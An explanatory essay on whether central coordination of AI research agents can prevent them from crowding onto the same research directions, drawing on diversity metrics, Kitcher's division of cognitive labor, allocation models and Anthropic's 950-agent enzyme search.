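# Whether central coordination of AI research agents removes crowding

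## What crowding is and how it is measured

An AI research agent is a system that does research with little human help. A large language model proposes ideas, writes and runs code to test them, reads the results and picks the next step. Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, say such agents now also review literature and write papers. Because an agent is software, a laboratory can run many copies at once. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, put nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, to work on the open problem of how to train a strong model when the only available teacher is a weaker one. Each copy worked in an isolated computing environment, shared findings with the others on a forum, and sent its attempts to a remote server for scoring. Each agent cost about $22 per hour of work.

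Nine agents explore nine times as much as one only if they try different things. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that copies without separate starting points quickly settled on similar ideas. This is crowding, the concentration of many agents on few directions. A direction is a line of research broad enough to hold many specific ideas. For example, reweighting the training data is a direction, and a particular weighting rule is an idea within it. *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse* (Azad and Baten, 2026) treats ideas as congestible resources, which lose value to each user as more people draw on them. That paper concerns people who take inspiration from the same chatbot, but the point also applies to a team of agents. A laboratory wants to know whether a coordinator, meaning the person, program or model that decides which agent works on what,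 can remove crowding by assigning directions.

### Why copies of one model choose alike

Training leaves a model with a learned prior, a tendency to treat some ideas as more likely or more promising than others. Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026), in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, contrast this with human knowledge, which is spread across people who each hold a small and idiosyncratic sample of it. Asked for new fitness products, a birdwatcher may suggest a hiking app that follows seasonal migration, which few other people would think of. A language model learns from the writing of millions of such people, but pre-training fits it to the pooled statistics of the whole corpus, with no separate record of each writer. Later training on human preferences averages over the raters. Every copy of the model then samples from the same merged distribution. Deng and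 colleagues studied consumer products, so extending their argument to research directions relies on the mechanism rather than on their data.

The copies can therefore make similar choices without communicating. Their choices are independent draws from the same lopsided distribution, so to anyone who does not know that distribution in advance, one agent's choice is good evidence about the next agent's. Random sampling makes the copies differ somewhat, as does whatever each has read and tried so far. Deng and colleagues also describe fixation, in which early ideas pull later ones toward them because a model conditions each new word on the words before it. For research agents, this may mean that a copy tends to stay near the idea it starts with, whether that is the obvious idea or a different one that someone gave it.

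Communication between agents is a separate cause of crowding. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) use the term structural coupling for interaction that shrinks the range each agent explores, and they argue that it matters more than the limits of the underlying model. Wen and colleagues' agents shared a forum, so if a team like theirs converges, the cause could be the common prior, imitation, or both, and closing the forum would stop only the imitation.

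### Duplication and omission

Crowding covers two losses. Duplication occurs when several agents do nearly the same work. Omission occurs when no agent pursues a worthwhile direction, because none proposes it or all dismiss it. A coordinator can eliminate duplication without reducing omission.

In an invented example, a field has 30 worthwhile directions, but a model only ever proposes 10 of them. It picks one with probability 0.4, one with 0.2, two with 0.1 each, and the other six with about 0.033 each. Nine agents using this model choose independently. The chance that at least one of them picks a direction of probability p is 1 − (1 − p)⁹, and the sum of these chances over the ten directions is the expected number covered. The chance is 0.99 for the most likely direction, 0.87 for the second, 0.61 for each of the two at 0.1, and 0.26 for each of the other six, for a total of about 4.7.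 Each agent has a 72% chance of sharing its direction with at least one other, and doubling the team to 18 raises coverage only to about 6.4.

With a coordinator that forbids repeats, 9 agents cover 9 directions, nearly twice as many as without one, and 10 agents cover 10. Neither arrangement covers more than 10 of the 30 directions, no matter how many agents there are, because the model never proposes the other 20.

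"Never" is a simplification, since a language model gives almost any text some small probability. Suppose each of the 20 missing directions has a probability of 0.0005. Nine independent agents would then reach, on average, 0.09 of them, and a 50% chance of reaching any particular one would take nearly 1,400 agents. This is still omission for a team choosing independently, but it may not be for a coordinator, which can ask the model for a long list and work down it. *Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation* (Ibrahim, Azad and Baten, 2026) suggests that a model may be able to give a wider range of answers than it does by default. The paper's method uses one planning call to have the model name broad directions, then divides the remaining calls evenly among them. It was tested on stories, slogans and unusual uses for everyday objects. If the same holds for research, the figure of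 10 is too low for a coordinator that asks for the full list, and much of the disagreement is about how much higher it should be.

The example is also too strict because it treats each direction as a job for one agent. Two agents in a broad direction may do quite different work rather than duplicate each other's, and it may be worth assigning three agents to the most promising direction.

Some argue that a single laboratory can prevent crowding by giving each agent a different research direction. Critics reply that if a model writes the list of directions, it will include only those that its training makes look promising. Others propose a mixed population, a team whose agents run on different underlying models, in the hope that models with different training overlook different things. *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) provides two terms that are useful for discussing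 this last proposal: in-model diversity is the variation among repeated outputs of one model, and cross-model diversity is the variation among outputs of different models.

### Three measures of variety

To measure crowding with Shannon entropy, an analyst sorts each agent's current idea into a method family, a category of similar techniques, and computes H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of agents in each family. The result, in bits, is zero when every agent is in one family and about 3.2 when nine agents occupy nine families. If nine agents split 6, 2 and 1 across three families, the entropy is about 1.2 bits, the same as for 2.3 equally popular families. Wen and colleagues had Claude sort the ideas into eleven families, including self-training, distillation, data filtering and a catch-all "other", and calculated the entropy across agents at each step of the run. They call a team's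 convergence on a few families "entropy collapse".

The number depends on how the analyst draws the categories, even when the agents' work stays the same. Splitting the family of six into two families of three raises the figure from 1.2 bits to 1.9, while merging the two small families lowers it to 0.9. When a model sorts the ideas of its own copies, distinctions that it tends to overlook could also be missing from the count.

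Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, adopt a division of diversity into variety (how many categories there are), balance (how evenly items fill them) and disparity (how different the categories are from one another). Entropy combines variety and balance but leaves out disparity, so nine minor variants of data reweighting score as high as nine unrelated methods if the analyst puts each in its own category. A single figure also can't show the shape of a distribution. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, asked 15 models for metaphors about time and found an effective number of 1.9 among answers that committed to a single metaphor. Of those answers, 85% used a river and the rest were scattered. Two equally common metaphors would have given an effective number of 2, which is almost the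 same, so it helps to look at the shares as well as the entropy.

Average cosine distance measures crowding without sorting ideas into categories. An embedding model converts each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with related meanings tend to have vectors that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors with the same direction and near 0 for the vectors of unrelated texts, and cosine distance is 1 minus the similarity. Tang and Yang average this distance over all pairs of ideas in a research area and call the result exploration breadth.

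Distance between texts does not reliably measure scientific difference. Deng and colleagues give two human suggestions that both amount to eating more fruit but have a similarity of only 0.37 because the wording differs. Two model-written ideas for different products, a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope, score 0.71, largely because both descriptions mention sensors, tracking and a companion app. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (Burtch, 2026) shows the same problem in code. Burtch combined five modelling approaches with five ways of naming variables and compared the resulting programs under two representations. A representation that counts short runs of symbols placed programs with the same variable names close together, while a neural embedding for code search placed programs with the same approach close together. A team's apparent variety can therefore depend on which representation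 the analyst picked.

Raw similarity scores are also hard to interpret without a baseline. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), a study of how much language models repeat themselves and one another, used pairs of answers to unrelated prompts, which have a median similarity of about 0.11. Schaeffer and colleagues instead used answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas. Those had median similarities of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of pairs scored above 0.8. Against this stricter baseline there was still some convergence, but much less than the original comparison implied. Proposals that address the same research problem in the same format presumably also score high even when their ideas differ.

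Azad and Baten measure crowding relative to people by dividing the average distance between independent model outputs by the average distance between independent human outputs on the same task. A ratio below 1 means the models crowd more than unaided people do. In the 30-direction field, two agents choose different directions 77% of the time, while two researchers from a group spread evenly over all 30 would do so 97% of the time. If distance is 0 for the same direction and 1 otherwise, the ratio is 0.8. Real researchers also cluster, so a ratio based on their actual choices would probably be closer to 1.

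*The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) introduced a measure of the effective number of distinct items in a set. For n ideas, K is the n-by-n matrix of their pairwise similarities, with ones on the diagonal. The eigenvalues λ of K/n are never negative and add up to one, so they behave like shares, and the score is exp(−Σ λ ln λ). It runs from 1, when all the ideas are identical, to n, when no two have anything in common. For the nine agents split 6, 2 and 1, if ideas are identical within a family and have no similarity across families, the eigenvalues are 6/9, 2/9 and 1/9 and the score is 2.3, which matches the figure from entropy. Unlike entropy, the Vendi score can also account for families that are partly alike.

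The Vendi score also remains sensitive when a set already contains many different groups. Going from 10 equally common and wholly different groups to 20 doubles the score, while the average distance in a large sample rises only from 0.90 to 0.95. Chen and colleagues had five experts judge which of two sets of proposals was more diverse, and the Vendi score agreed with them in 87% of comparisons, against 81% for average cosine distance. Su and colleagues tested 21 measures on data whose diversity they controlled. They advise against average distance altogether and rank the Vendi score second overall, behind a measure that builds a graph over the embeddings. However, their natural texts were Wikipedia sentences, and individual measures behaved differently depending on the embedding model.

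Friedman and Dieng let the user choose the similarity function, and if the user chooses text embeddings, any faults in the embeddings carry over to the Vendi score. The similarities that Deng and colleagues report give a Vendi score of 1.9 for the two suggestions about fruit and 1.5 for the kettlebell and jump rope, although the fruit pair should have the lower score.

All three measures use only the ideas a team produced, so none of them can detect directions the team missed. If nine agents each take a different one of the ten directions the model knows, and those nine are completely dissimilar, entropy and the Vendi score both reach their maximum even though 21 of the field's 30 directions remain unexplored. Incoherent ideas can also score well. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), random combinations of research concepts formed the most diverse set.

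Finding omissions requires an outside record of what was worth doing. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) freezes a field's literature at the end of 2025, has agents write proposals from it, and compares these with the papers that human researchers published in 2026. It compares the literature that the proposals and papers cite in two directions. The first measures how closely each proposal resembles some human paper, and a team can score well on this even if all its proposals come from one narrow corner of the field. The second measures how closely each human paper resembles some proposal, which reveals omissions by identifying the papers that no agent came near. To compare ideas, *IdeaTaste* counts how many parts of the human papers, such as the problem, the approach and the research plan, are shared by at least one nearby proposal, and gives rarer matches more weight.

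Models can neglect certain kinds of contribution as well as certain topics. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) reports that models keep combining a prominent concept with a neighbouring one, while people more often replace a faulty component or separate two mechanisms that others had confused. Human papers are an imperfect basis for comparison, because researchers follow fashions and some of what they publish was not worth pursuing. The comparison would also miss any good direction that both people and models have overlooked.

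## The case that one lab can assign its agents different directions

Philosophers of science argued for deliberately dividing research long before labs had teams of AI agents. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines a community of chemists trying to find the structure of an important molecule. They can use X-ray crystallography, or they can build models and guess. Everyone agrees that crystallography gives a chemist the better chance, so every chemist chooses it. But in this story only model-building would have worked, so the community never finds the answer. Someone with authority over the chemists would have assigned some of them to build models.

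The ruler doesn't need to change anyone's opinion, because a chemist can work on one method while believing that the other is more promising. Kitcher points out that someone who cares only about personally reaching the truth has little reason to do this, but a chemist in a group does have a reason if the group can spare a few members for the less likely option. Kitcher's historical example is the geologist Alexander du Toit, who kept developing the theory of continental drift in the 1920s and 1930s, when geophysicists seemed to have shown that the forces it required were impossibly large. Geology was better off for having a few people like du Toit, even if he may have been unreasonable.

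Kitcher's imaginary ruler has complete control of the scientific workforce and never misjudges the merits of a theory. A laboratory that runs AI agents has nearly as much control over them, but it can misjudge theories, so the case for central assignment depends partly on how much a coordinator can achieve with fallible judgment.

### Ten agents and two methods

Suppose that a lab has ten agents and two rival methods, at most one of which is right. The first method has a 60% chance of being right and the second has a 30% chance, however many agents work on it. On the right method, each agent has an independent 30% chance of success, so the chance that n agents all fail is 0.7ⁿ. The probability that n agents succeed is therefore 0.6(1 − 0.7ⁿ) on the first method and 0.3(1 − 0.7ⁿ) on the second. Since the methods can't both be right, the lab's overall chance of success is the sum of the probabilities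 for the two methods.

| Agents on the first method | Agents on the second method | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.58 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.72 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.76 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.75 |
| 0 | 10 | 0.29 |

If ten agents all back the likelier method, the lab has a 58% chance of success. A planner who moves four of them to the second method raises it to 76%. The gain comes from diminishing returns. The first agent on the first method adds 0.18 to the chance of success, the second adds 0.126, the third adds 0.088 and the tenth adds less than 0.01. The first agent on the second method adds 0.09, so the planner should split even a team of three. Keeping all ten together would make sense only if the first method were about 25 times as likely to be right as the second.

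Kitcher gives a general formula for dividing N workers between two methods. It assumes that n workers on a method have a p(1 − e^(−kn)) chance of success, where p is the upper limit of that chance and k measures how quickly it rises as workers are added. The best number to put on the first method is then (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂)/2k. In the example, k is about 0.36 and the formula gives 5.97, or six agents in practice. Splitting becomes more attractive as the team grows, as k rises and as the two methods' prospects get closer. Cheap copies of a capable model make a larger team and a higher k easier to achieve.

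The coordinator can also do well when its estimates are badly wrong. Suppose it swaps the two methods' chances of being right, giving 0.6 to the method with a 0.3 chance and 0.3 to the method with a 0.6 chance. A six–four split favouring the less likely method still succeeds 72% of the time, compared with 29% if every agent works on that method. Splitting the agents protects against misjudging the methods on the list, but not against leaving a good method off it, which is the problem critics of central assignment focus on.

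The formula assumes that agents' attempts at a method are independent, which is more realistic for people than for copies of a model. If copies working on the same method mostly repeat one another, returns diminish faster than the formula implies. That strengthens the case for spreading agents over different methods, but it also means a coordinator may have to assign different ideas within each method.

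### How credit does part of the planner's work

Human scientists spread out across methods even though nobody directs them all. Kitcher suggests that ambition is one reason. In a second imaginary community, the chemists care only about a prize for finding the structure, and everyone working on the successful method has an equal chance of winning it. With the numbers above, ten chemists on the first method each have a 5.8% chance of the prize. One who switches to the second method has a 9% chance, so someone will switch. A second chemist also gains by switching. After that, a chemist on the first method has a 7.1% chance and would have only 6.6% after switching, so the community settles with eight on the first method and two on the second. It succeeds 72% of the time, which captures more than three quarters of the advantage a planner would bring.

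*The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (Strevens, 2003) applies the same idea to the priority rule, the custom of giving the first person to make a discovery nearly all the credit, however close others were. Strevens explains the rule as a way to allocate effort among research programs. It works especially well when a second success adds little to what society gained from the first, as is usual with discoveries. The rule makes a crowded program unattractive to newcomers, because someone else would probably make the discovery first.

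The mechanism can stall, however, when a method needs a critical mass of workers before it produces much, a case Kitcher considers. Suppose four people can realize a second method's full promise, two can realize half of it, and one can realize about 16%. If all ten chemists work on the first method, each has a 6% chance of the prize. A chemist who switched alone would have a 4.7% chance, so nobody switches, although two who switched together would have 7.5% each. Kitcher's remedy is "local autocracy", meaning laboratory directors who can move several people at once. A central coordinator could immediately send four agents to the second method and raise the chance of success from 60% to 90%.

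Credit also divides scientists well between projects only if they know what others are doing. Muldoon and Weisberg (2011), in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, simulated 500 scientists choosing between an easier and a harder project, with rewards proportional to what each added to a project's chance of success. The model placed the scientists at random on a surface and let each see only the choices of colleagues within a set radius. When they could all see each other, they divided themselves well, with a majority on the harder project, which needed more people. At a radius of 12 units, the majority chose the easier project. Below 7 units, a radius at which each scientist saw roughly an eighth of the community, nobody worked on the harder one.

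A second simulation let the scientists disagree about how difficult each project was, but kept their average belief correct. Between 1% and 7% of them ended up on the wrong project, depending on how much their beliefs varied, and the share reached nearly 12% when the projects differed more in difficulty. Muldoon and Weisberg doubt that real scientists often have the knowledge these models require. A researcher knows what the neighbouring group is doing, but rarely how many people worldwide are working on the same problem. Strevens (2013), in *Herding and the quest for credit*, also examines ways the priority rule can fail to divide labour well.

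These results are criticisms of the invisible hand, so they make central assignment look better by comparison. A coordinator of AI agents can know exactly how many are on each project because it assigned them, but its estimates of difficulty will still be uncertain. Agents acting on one shared estimate will not disagree with one another, but they will all be wrong if the estimate is wrong, so the coordinator needs the kind of hedging described above.

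### What a lab has that a scientific community lacks

A lab can assign an agent an unpromising or unpopular direction without offering it credit or designing a reward that makes the direction worth choosing. A sensible supervisor would hesitate to ask the same of a doctoral student, who may struggle to find a job after spending three years on a direction that fails. The agent may still leave its assigned direction once its own experiments begin, and whether it does has to be tested.

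A lab can also log every prompt, program, experiment and score, whereas a scientific field mostly sees finished papers. This difference matters most for failures. If six groups have abandoned a method, a seventh may start on it without knowing, because journals rarely publish failures and the groups have little reason to write them up. Agents inside one lab can report a failed result to the coordinator within minutes.

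A lab can also reassign its agents easily. Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, observes that switching methods is always a burden for a scientist, who has to learn new techniques, perhaps buy new equipment, and give up a reputation in the old area. Viola also argues that institutions, and not only an invisible hand, help to divide scientific labour, so planned AI research differs less from human research than it may seem to. Funding agencies and laboratory heads already plan, but slowly and with people who may refuse. A coordinator can stop an agent, give it a summary of another direction and restart it within the hour, although the agent loses whatever understanding the summary leaves out.

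Finally, a coordinator can have agents repeat each other's work when that is useful. Romero (2017), in *Novelty vs. Replicability*, argues that the priority rule discourages scientists from repeating one another's experiments, since the second person to obtain a result gets little credit. This weakens Strevens's defence of the rule, because a division of labour is efficient only if the findings are sound. A lab can assign one agent to find a result and two more to try to reproduce it.

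### Stepping on toes

Economists have a parameter for what these advantages might be worth. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, describes the production of new ideas with an equation that is usually written

Ȧ = δ L^λ A^φ

Here Ȧ is the rate at which new ideas appear, L is the number of researchers, A is the stock of existing ideas and δ is a constant. The exponent φ determines whether past discoveries make new ones easier or harder to find. The exponent λ, between 0 and 1, measures how well research divides among people working at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers produce twice as many ideas. If λ is below 1, they produce fewer than twice as many because some of them duplicate each other's work, which economists call stepping on toes. With λ at 0.5, doubling the number of researchers raises output by 41%, and nine researchers produce three times as much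 as one.

In the invented field with 30 worthwhile directions, going from 9 agents to 18 raised the expected number of directions covered from 4.7 to 6.4 when agents chose independently, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.46. A coordinator that forbids repeats would in effect raise λ to 1 until the model's ten directions run out, after which λ would be 0. An exponent near 1 over one range of team sizes is therefore weak evidence about much larger teams.

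In human economies, λ may also reflect losses other than crowding. If a country doubles its number of researchers, the new ones may be less able than the old, and the larger workforce spends more time communicating. Copies of an AI model, however, are all equally able. Where the hardware allows, a lab can also use some of its computing power to make agents faster instead of running more of them. One agent doing two tasks in sequence can avoid repeating work more easily than two agents working in parallel.

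In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that a group of nearly identical programs with a common goal would avoid many of the coordination problems of human organizations. In *What Fully Automated Firms Will Look Like* (2025), the podcaster and essayist Dwarkesh Patel argues more broadly that people underestimate the collective advantages of digital workers, which a firm can copy at will and which can share what they know far more completely than human employees can. In such a firm, whatever one copy learned about a failed direction could be available to all the others.

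Neither argument yields an estimate of λ, and neither rules out more crowding. Copies are easier to coordinate because they share goals and communicate easily, but they are also more likely to need coordination because they share a learned prior. Without it, a thousand copies may well duplicate one another's work more than a thousand people would. Optimists can reasonably claim that a lab can deal with this problem much more easily than a scientific community can.

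### From a list to an assignment

Central assignment is a loop that starts with the coordinator listing possible directions. There should be more directions than agents, so that the coordinator can discard some. The coordinator can prompt a model for broad approaches in a single planning call, as Ibrahim, Azad and Baten did for creative tasks, or take directions from researchers and the published literature. Each direction needs a rough estimate of its promise and a description precise enough to determine which work belongs to it.

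Next the coordinator merges entries that describe the same direction in different words. A list of 40 has only 780 pairs, so a program can embed each description and compute the similarity of every pair. Similar wording is an unreliable sign of similar ideas, so rather than automatically grouping pairs above a threshold, it would be safer to have a person or a model check whether the same experiments would serve both directions in each high-scoring pair. A missed duplicate wastes some of an agent's time but will show up in the logs, whereas a mistaken merger can remove a direction without leaving any trace in the results.

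Third, the coordinator has to allocate the agents. If they are identical copies, it only has to decide how many to send in each direction. When returns diminish steadily, the best allocation comes from placing agents one at a time, each where it adds most to the chance of success. In the two-method example, this sends the first two agents to the first method, the third to the second method, and so on until the split is six and four. Where a direction needs a critical mass, a single agent may add almost nothing, so the coordinator has to compare whole groups instead.

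As the agents work, the coordinator logs what they tried and how it turned out, and it has to decide who may read the log. If every agent sees every promising score, the agents may abandon their own directions for the one with the best score so far, which is the structural coupling that Chen and colleagues warn about. As a compromise, the coordinator could read everything but send each agent only the results relevant to its own direction, including other agents' failed experiments that it might otherwise repeat. This would help keep the agents on separate directions but lose some of the benefit of shared knowledge.

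As results come in, the coordinator updates its estimates and reallocates the agents. Suppose that six agents try the first method and four the second, and all ten fail. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the first method is right falls from 60% to 29%, while the chance for the second stays just under 30%, because fewer attempts at it have failed. If fresh attempts have the same 30% chance of succeeding on the right method, the next round should divide the agents five and five. The chance that neither method is right has risen from 10% to 41%, which is a good reason to add methods to the list. A scientist who hadn't heard about the ten failures would still give the first method a 60% chance of being right.

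Most directions don't simply succeed or fail, so a coordinator may have a series of scores for each one. Choosing among them is what statisticians call a bandit problem, after slot machines with unknown payouts. Playing the best machine so far earns more now, but trying the others might reveal a better one. A standard solution ranks each direction by its average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, plus a bonus of √(2 ln t / n), where t is the total number of trials and n is the number in that direction. If a lab has two directions, one averaging 0.5 after 20 trials and the other averaging 0.4 after only 2, their totals are 1.06 and 2.16, so the second receives the next agent. The average may be the wrong thing to track in research, since a lab usually cares about its best result, but the bonus still steers agents toward neglected directions.

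Early estimates of how promising a research direction is deserve particular suspicion. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI research systems up to June 2026, reports that ideas from AI systems often look good on paper but get worse once implemented, and that models don't judge novelty reliably. A coordinator that fixed its whole allocation at the start would have to rely on such judgments of untested ideas, while one that starts broadly and reallocates often can use experimental results instead.

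### Systems that divide a search

Some working systems already do part of this coordination, though not always to give agents different directions. Research & Development World describes Claude Science, an Anthropic product in which a coordinating agent starts specialist agents for individual tasks and a reviewer agent checks citations and calculations. This divides the work by task, so five specialists can work on different parts of one idea without the lab exploring any others.

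Google's AI co-scientist, described in *Towards an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis et al., 2025), comes closer to the full loop. A scientist states a research goal in ordinary language, and a supervisor agent turns it into a plan and divides the work among specialized agents. A generation agent proposes hypotheses and a reflection agent reviews them. A ranking agent then compares hypotheses in pairs in a tournament with chess-style ratings, and an evolution agent tries to improve the strongest ones. A meta-review agent identifies recurring criticisms and passes them back to the other agents.

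The proximity agent calculates how similar the hypotheses are and builds a graph in which close ones are neighbours, so that the system can cluster related ideas and remove duplicates. The supervisor keeps statistics on the tournament's progress and uses them mainly to allocate effort among activities, such as generating new hypotheses or refining old ones. The co-scientist checks for overlap after its agents have proposed ideas, whereas a coordinator that hands out directions tries to prevent it beforehand. A lab can easily combine the two approaches. Anthropic's experiment with nine copies of Claude used deliberately vague starting points to send the copies in different directions from the start.

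Evolutionary search can maintain variety without naming any directions. In AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, language models propose changes to a program, an automatic evaluator scores the result, and a database stores good programs as starting points for further changes. If the database kept only the highest scorers, it would soon fill with variants of one successful program. To prevent this, it borrows from two older techniques, niches and islands.

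MAP-Elites, a niche method, divides the possible programs into cells according to chosen features, such as length or structure, and keeps the best program in each cell. A program competes only with others in its cell, so a mediocre one survives if its cell has nothing better. The island method runs several populations side by side with little contact between them. FunSearch, an earlier DeepMind system, periodically emptied the half of its islands with the worst results and restarted each from a good program on a surviving island. This is a crude way to move effort away from failing lines of search while leaving the surviving islands undisturbed.

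Islands prevent imitation because their populations rarely exchange solutions. They don't stop two islands from finding the same idea independently, which is likely when the same model proposes the changes on both. Niches do prevent this duplication, but only along the features that someone chose to measure. Both methods also rely on an automatic score that is easy to compute, which AlphaEvolve has and much scientific research lacks. The principle of protecting a weaker line of work from immediate comparison with the leader does carry over to research agents. A coordinator can apply it by not reallocating agents until each direction has had a fair trial.

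### Anthropic's search with 950 agents

The largest recent example comes from biology. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* announced the first results of a new life sciences group. About 950 Claude agents had spent 21 hours searching DNA databases. They were looking at reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. One agent found a family of these enzymes in viruses that infect bacteria. The enzymes were next to a long array of repeated DNA, a pattern that resembles CRISPR, the bacterial system behind modern gene editing.

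In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues explain that researchers normally search databases of billions of protein sequences with programs that sort them by features chosen in advance. These programs miss any oddity that nobody thought to specify. A human expert would notice it but can't read that much data, so the team used agents. The agents surveyed reverse transcriptases across 1.9 billion clusters of related proteins, and the session transcripts show Claude recognizing the unusual repeats by reading the DNA directly. Kanchwala (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude Discovers New Enzyme System*, reports that the agents analysed over 200,000 sequences. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic says Claude discovered novel enzyme system* (2026) reports that they identified 3,500 candidate systems and narrowed them to 20 for further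 study.

A search like this is well suited to central assignment because the list of things to search already exists. Dividing 200,000 sequences evenly among 950 agents gives each about 210. Agents with separate shares can't duplicate each other's work even if they think identically, and together they cover the whole set. They may still all overlook the same kind of oddity because they share the same prior. Most research problems don't come with such a list. For example, nobody has a full list of the possible ways to train a strong model from a weak teacher, so a lab can't divide them into 950 equal shares.

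Anthropic says that Claude worked "with only high-level direction from our scientists", but how much direction they gave became part of a public dispute. People made the broadest choice, since Yoon and colleagues write that they picked reverse transcriptases as a test case, and people carried out the laboratory experiments that followed. Hunt (2026), in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, reports the view of Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist whose team in Copenhagen had unpublished work that Mestre called "essentially the same finding". Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. If so, the search is still a successful case of central assignment, but it is weaker evidence on whether a model could have chosen where to look.

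Other biologists questioned how much the agents had discovered. According to *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, one widely shared objection was that finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what the system does. At the time of the announcement, Constantin noted in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (2026) that nobody knew its function. The objection concerns the value of the result more than the division of labour. Scanning a huge collection for anomalies splits well among hundreds of agents, but explaining a single anomaly may not.

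The Copenhagen team's work also shows a limit of coordination within one lab. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) reports that the team had been studying the same enzymes for four years. Mestre had discussed the research with Claude and wondered whether Anthropic had learned from those conversations. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports the company's reply that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team cannot read them. By that account, the two groups reached the same enzymes independently. Anthropic's coordinator could have kept all 950 agents from repeating one another's work and still had no way to learn that the Copenhagen team was already studying the enzymes.

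## The case that the coordinator's own priors narrow the choice

Assigning agents to different directions spreads them across the coordinator's list but adds no new directions to it. In the two-method example, there is a 0.1 chance that neither method is right, and no way of dividing the agents between the two methods helps in that case. In real research, the chance that the right direction is missing from the list may be much larger. If the coordinator is a model, the learned prior that would have made its agents crowd together also limits which directions it can assign. Assignment then removes duplicated work, but the directions the coordinator omits remain unexplored.

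*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) raises a similar worry about AI in the natural sciences. Its running example is the search for solid electrolytes, materials that could replace the liquid in a lithium battery. Two families, LLZO and NASICON, dominate the published work, and Bisht and colleagues expect AI systems to keep proposing them while neglecting less familiar chemistries.

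### Five points where the prior enters

A coordinator for the electrolyte search would begin by listing candidate chemistries. A promising one can be missing because the model didn't generate it, even though the model never considered and rejected it.

The coordinator also decides which entries count as different. A model trained on a lot of text about LLZO can divide it into many directions, but may group everything its training data barely covered under one heading. If the list has eight variants of the two familiar families and one entry for all other chemistries, an even split of nine agents assigns eight of them to the familiar families.

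Budgets are a third way the coordinator's priors can narrow the choice. Swapping the estimates for the two methods did the lab little harm, but an extreme underestimate can do much more. The tenth agent on the first method adds about 0.007 to the chance of success. If the coordinator gives the second method a 2% chance of being right, the first agent there appears to add only 0.006. All ten agents therefore go to the first method, as if the second were not on the list. If the second method's true chance was 30%, the lab succeeds 58% of the time instead of 76%.

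Someone then has to interpret the early results. In *Unconceived alternatives and conservatism in science* (2015), the philosopher Kyle Stanford cites an experiment in which reviewers rated made-up studies of conventional treatments above equally strong studies of unorthodox ones. AI agents have a related weakness. Bisht and colleagues report that in an evaluation of more than 25,000 agent runs, the agents ignored evidence in 68% of the records and revised a refuted belief in only 26% of cases.

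Directions that produce scores quickly also have an advantage. A University of Chicago summary of a study of 41.3 million papers reports that AI adoption shrinks the range of topics scientists study by 4.63%, as they move to areas with plenty of data. The study is about people who use AI tools, but a coordinator that reallocates agents by score has the same reason to favour directions that are easy to measure.

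Finally, the coordinator drops directions, and its mistakes here go undetected, as with mistaken mergers, because nobody runs the experiments that would expose them. Bisht and colleagues cite Dan Shechtman, who in 1982 observed a crystal pattern with a five-fold symmetry that accepted theory ruled out. They argue that a statistical model would probably have discarded the observation, which eventually won Shechtman a Nobel Prize.

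Ignoring implausible results is often right, though. In *The Republic of Science*, Polanyi (1962) describes experiments that Lord Rayleigh published in 1947, apparently showing that hydrogen atoms striking a metal wire gave it far more energy than anyone thought possible. Physicists could find no fault in the experiments, but didn't believe them or bother to repeat them, and seem to have missed nothing. A coordinator, too, has too few agents to pursue every implausible result.

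### Polanyi's argument against central direction

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, accepted that scientific opinion would sometimes suppress good work, but he wanted that opinion to come from many independent scientists with no authority above them. In one essay, he compared science to a huge jigsaw puzzle that a group of helpers must finish quickly. Giving each helper an equal share of the pieces fails, because few pieces in any one share fit together. Giving each a complete set and combining the results later is hardly better than using one good solver. The helpers do best working on a single puzzle in sight of one another, so that when one of them fits a piece, the rest can look for the next step it allows. Polanyi thought a single authority would reduce the group's effectiveness to that of the person in charge.

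The argument depends on each step being chosen by whoever is most competent to choose it. In science that competence is scattered, because no scientist understands more than a tiny fraction of the whole. But each can judge some neighbouring fields, and scientific opinion is made up of thousands of these overlapping judgments.

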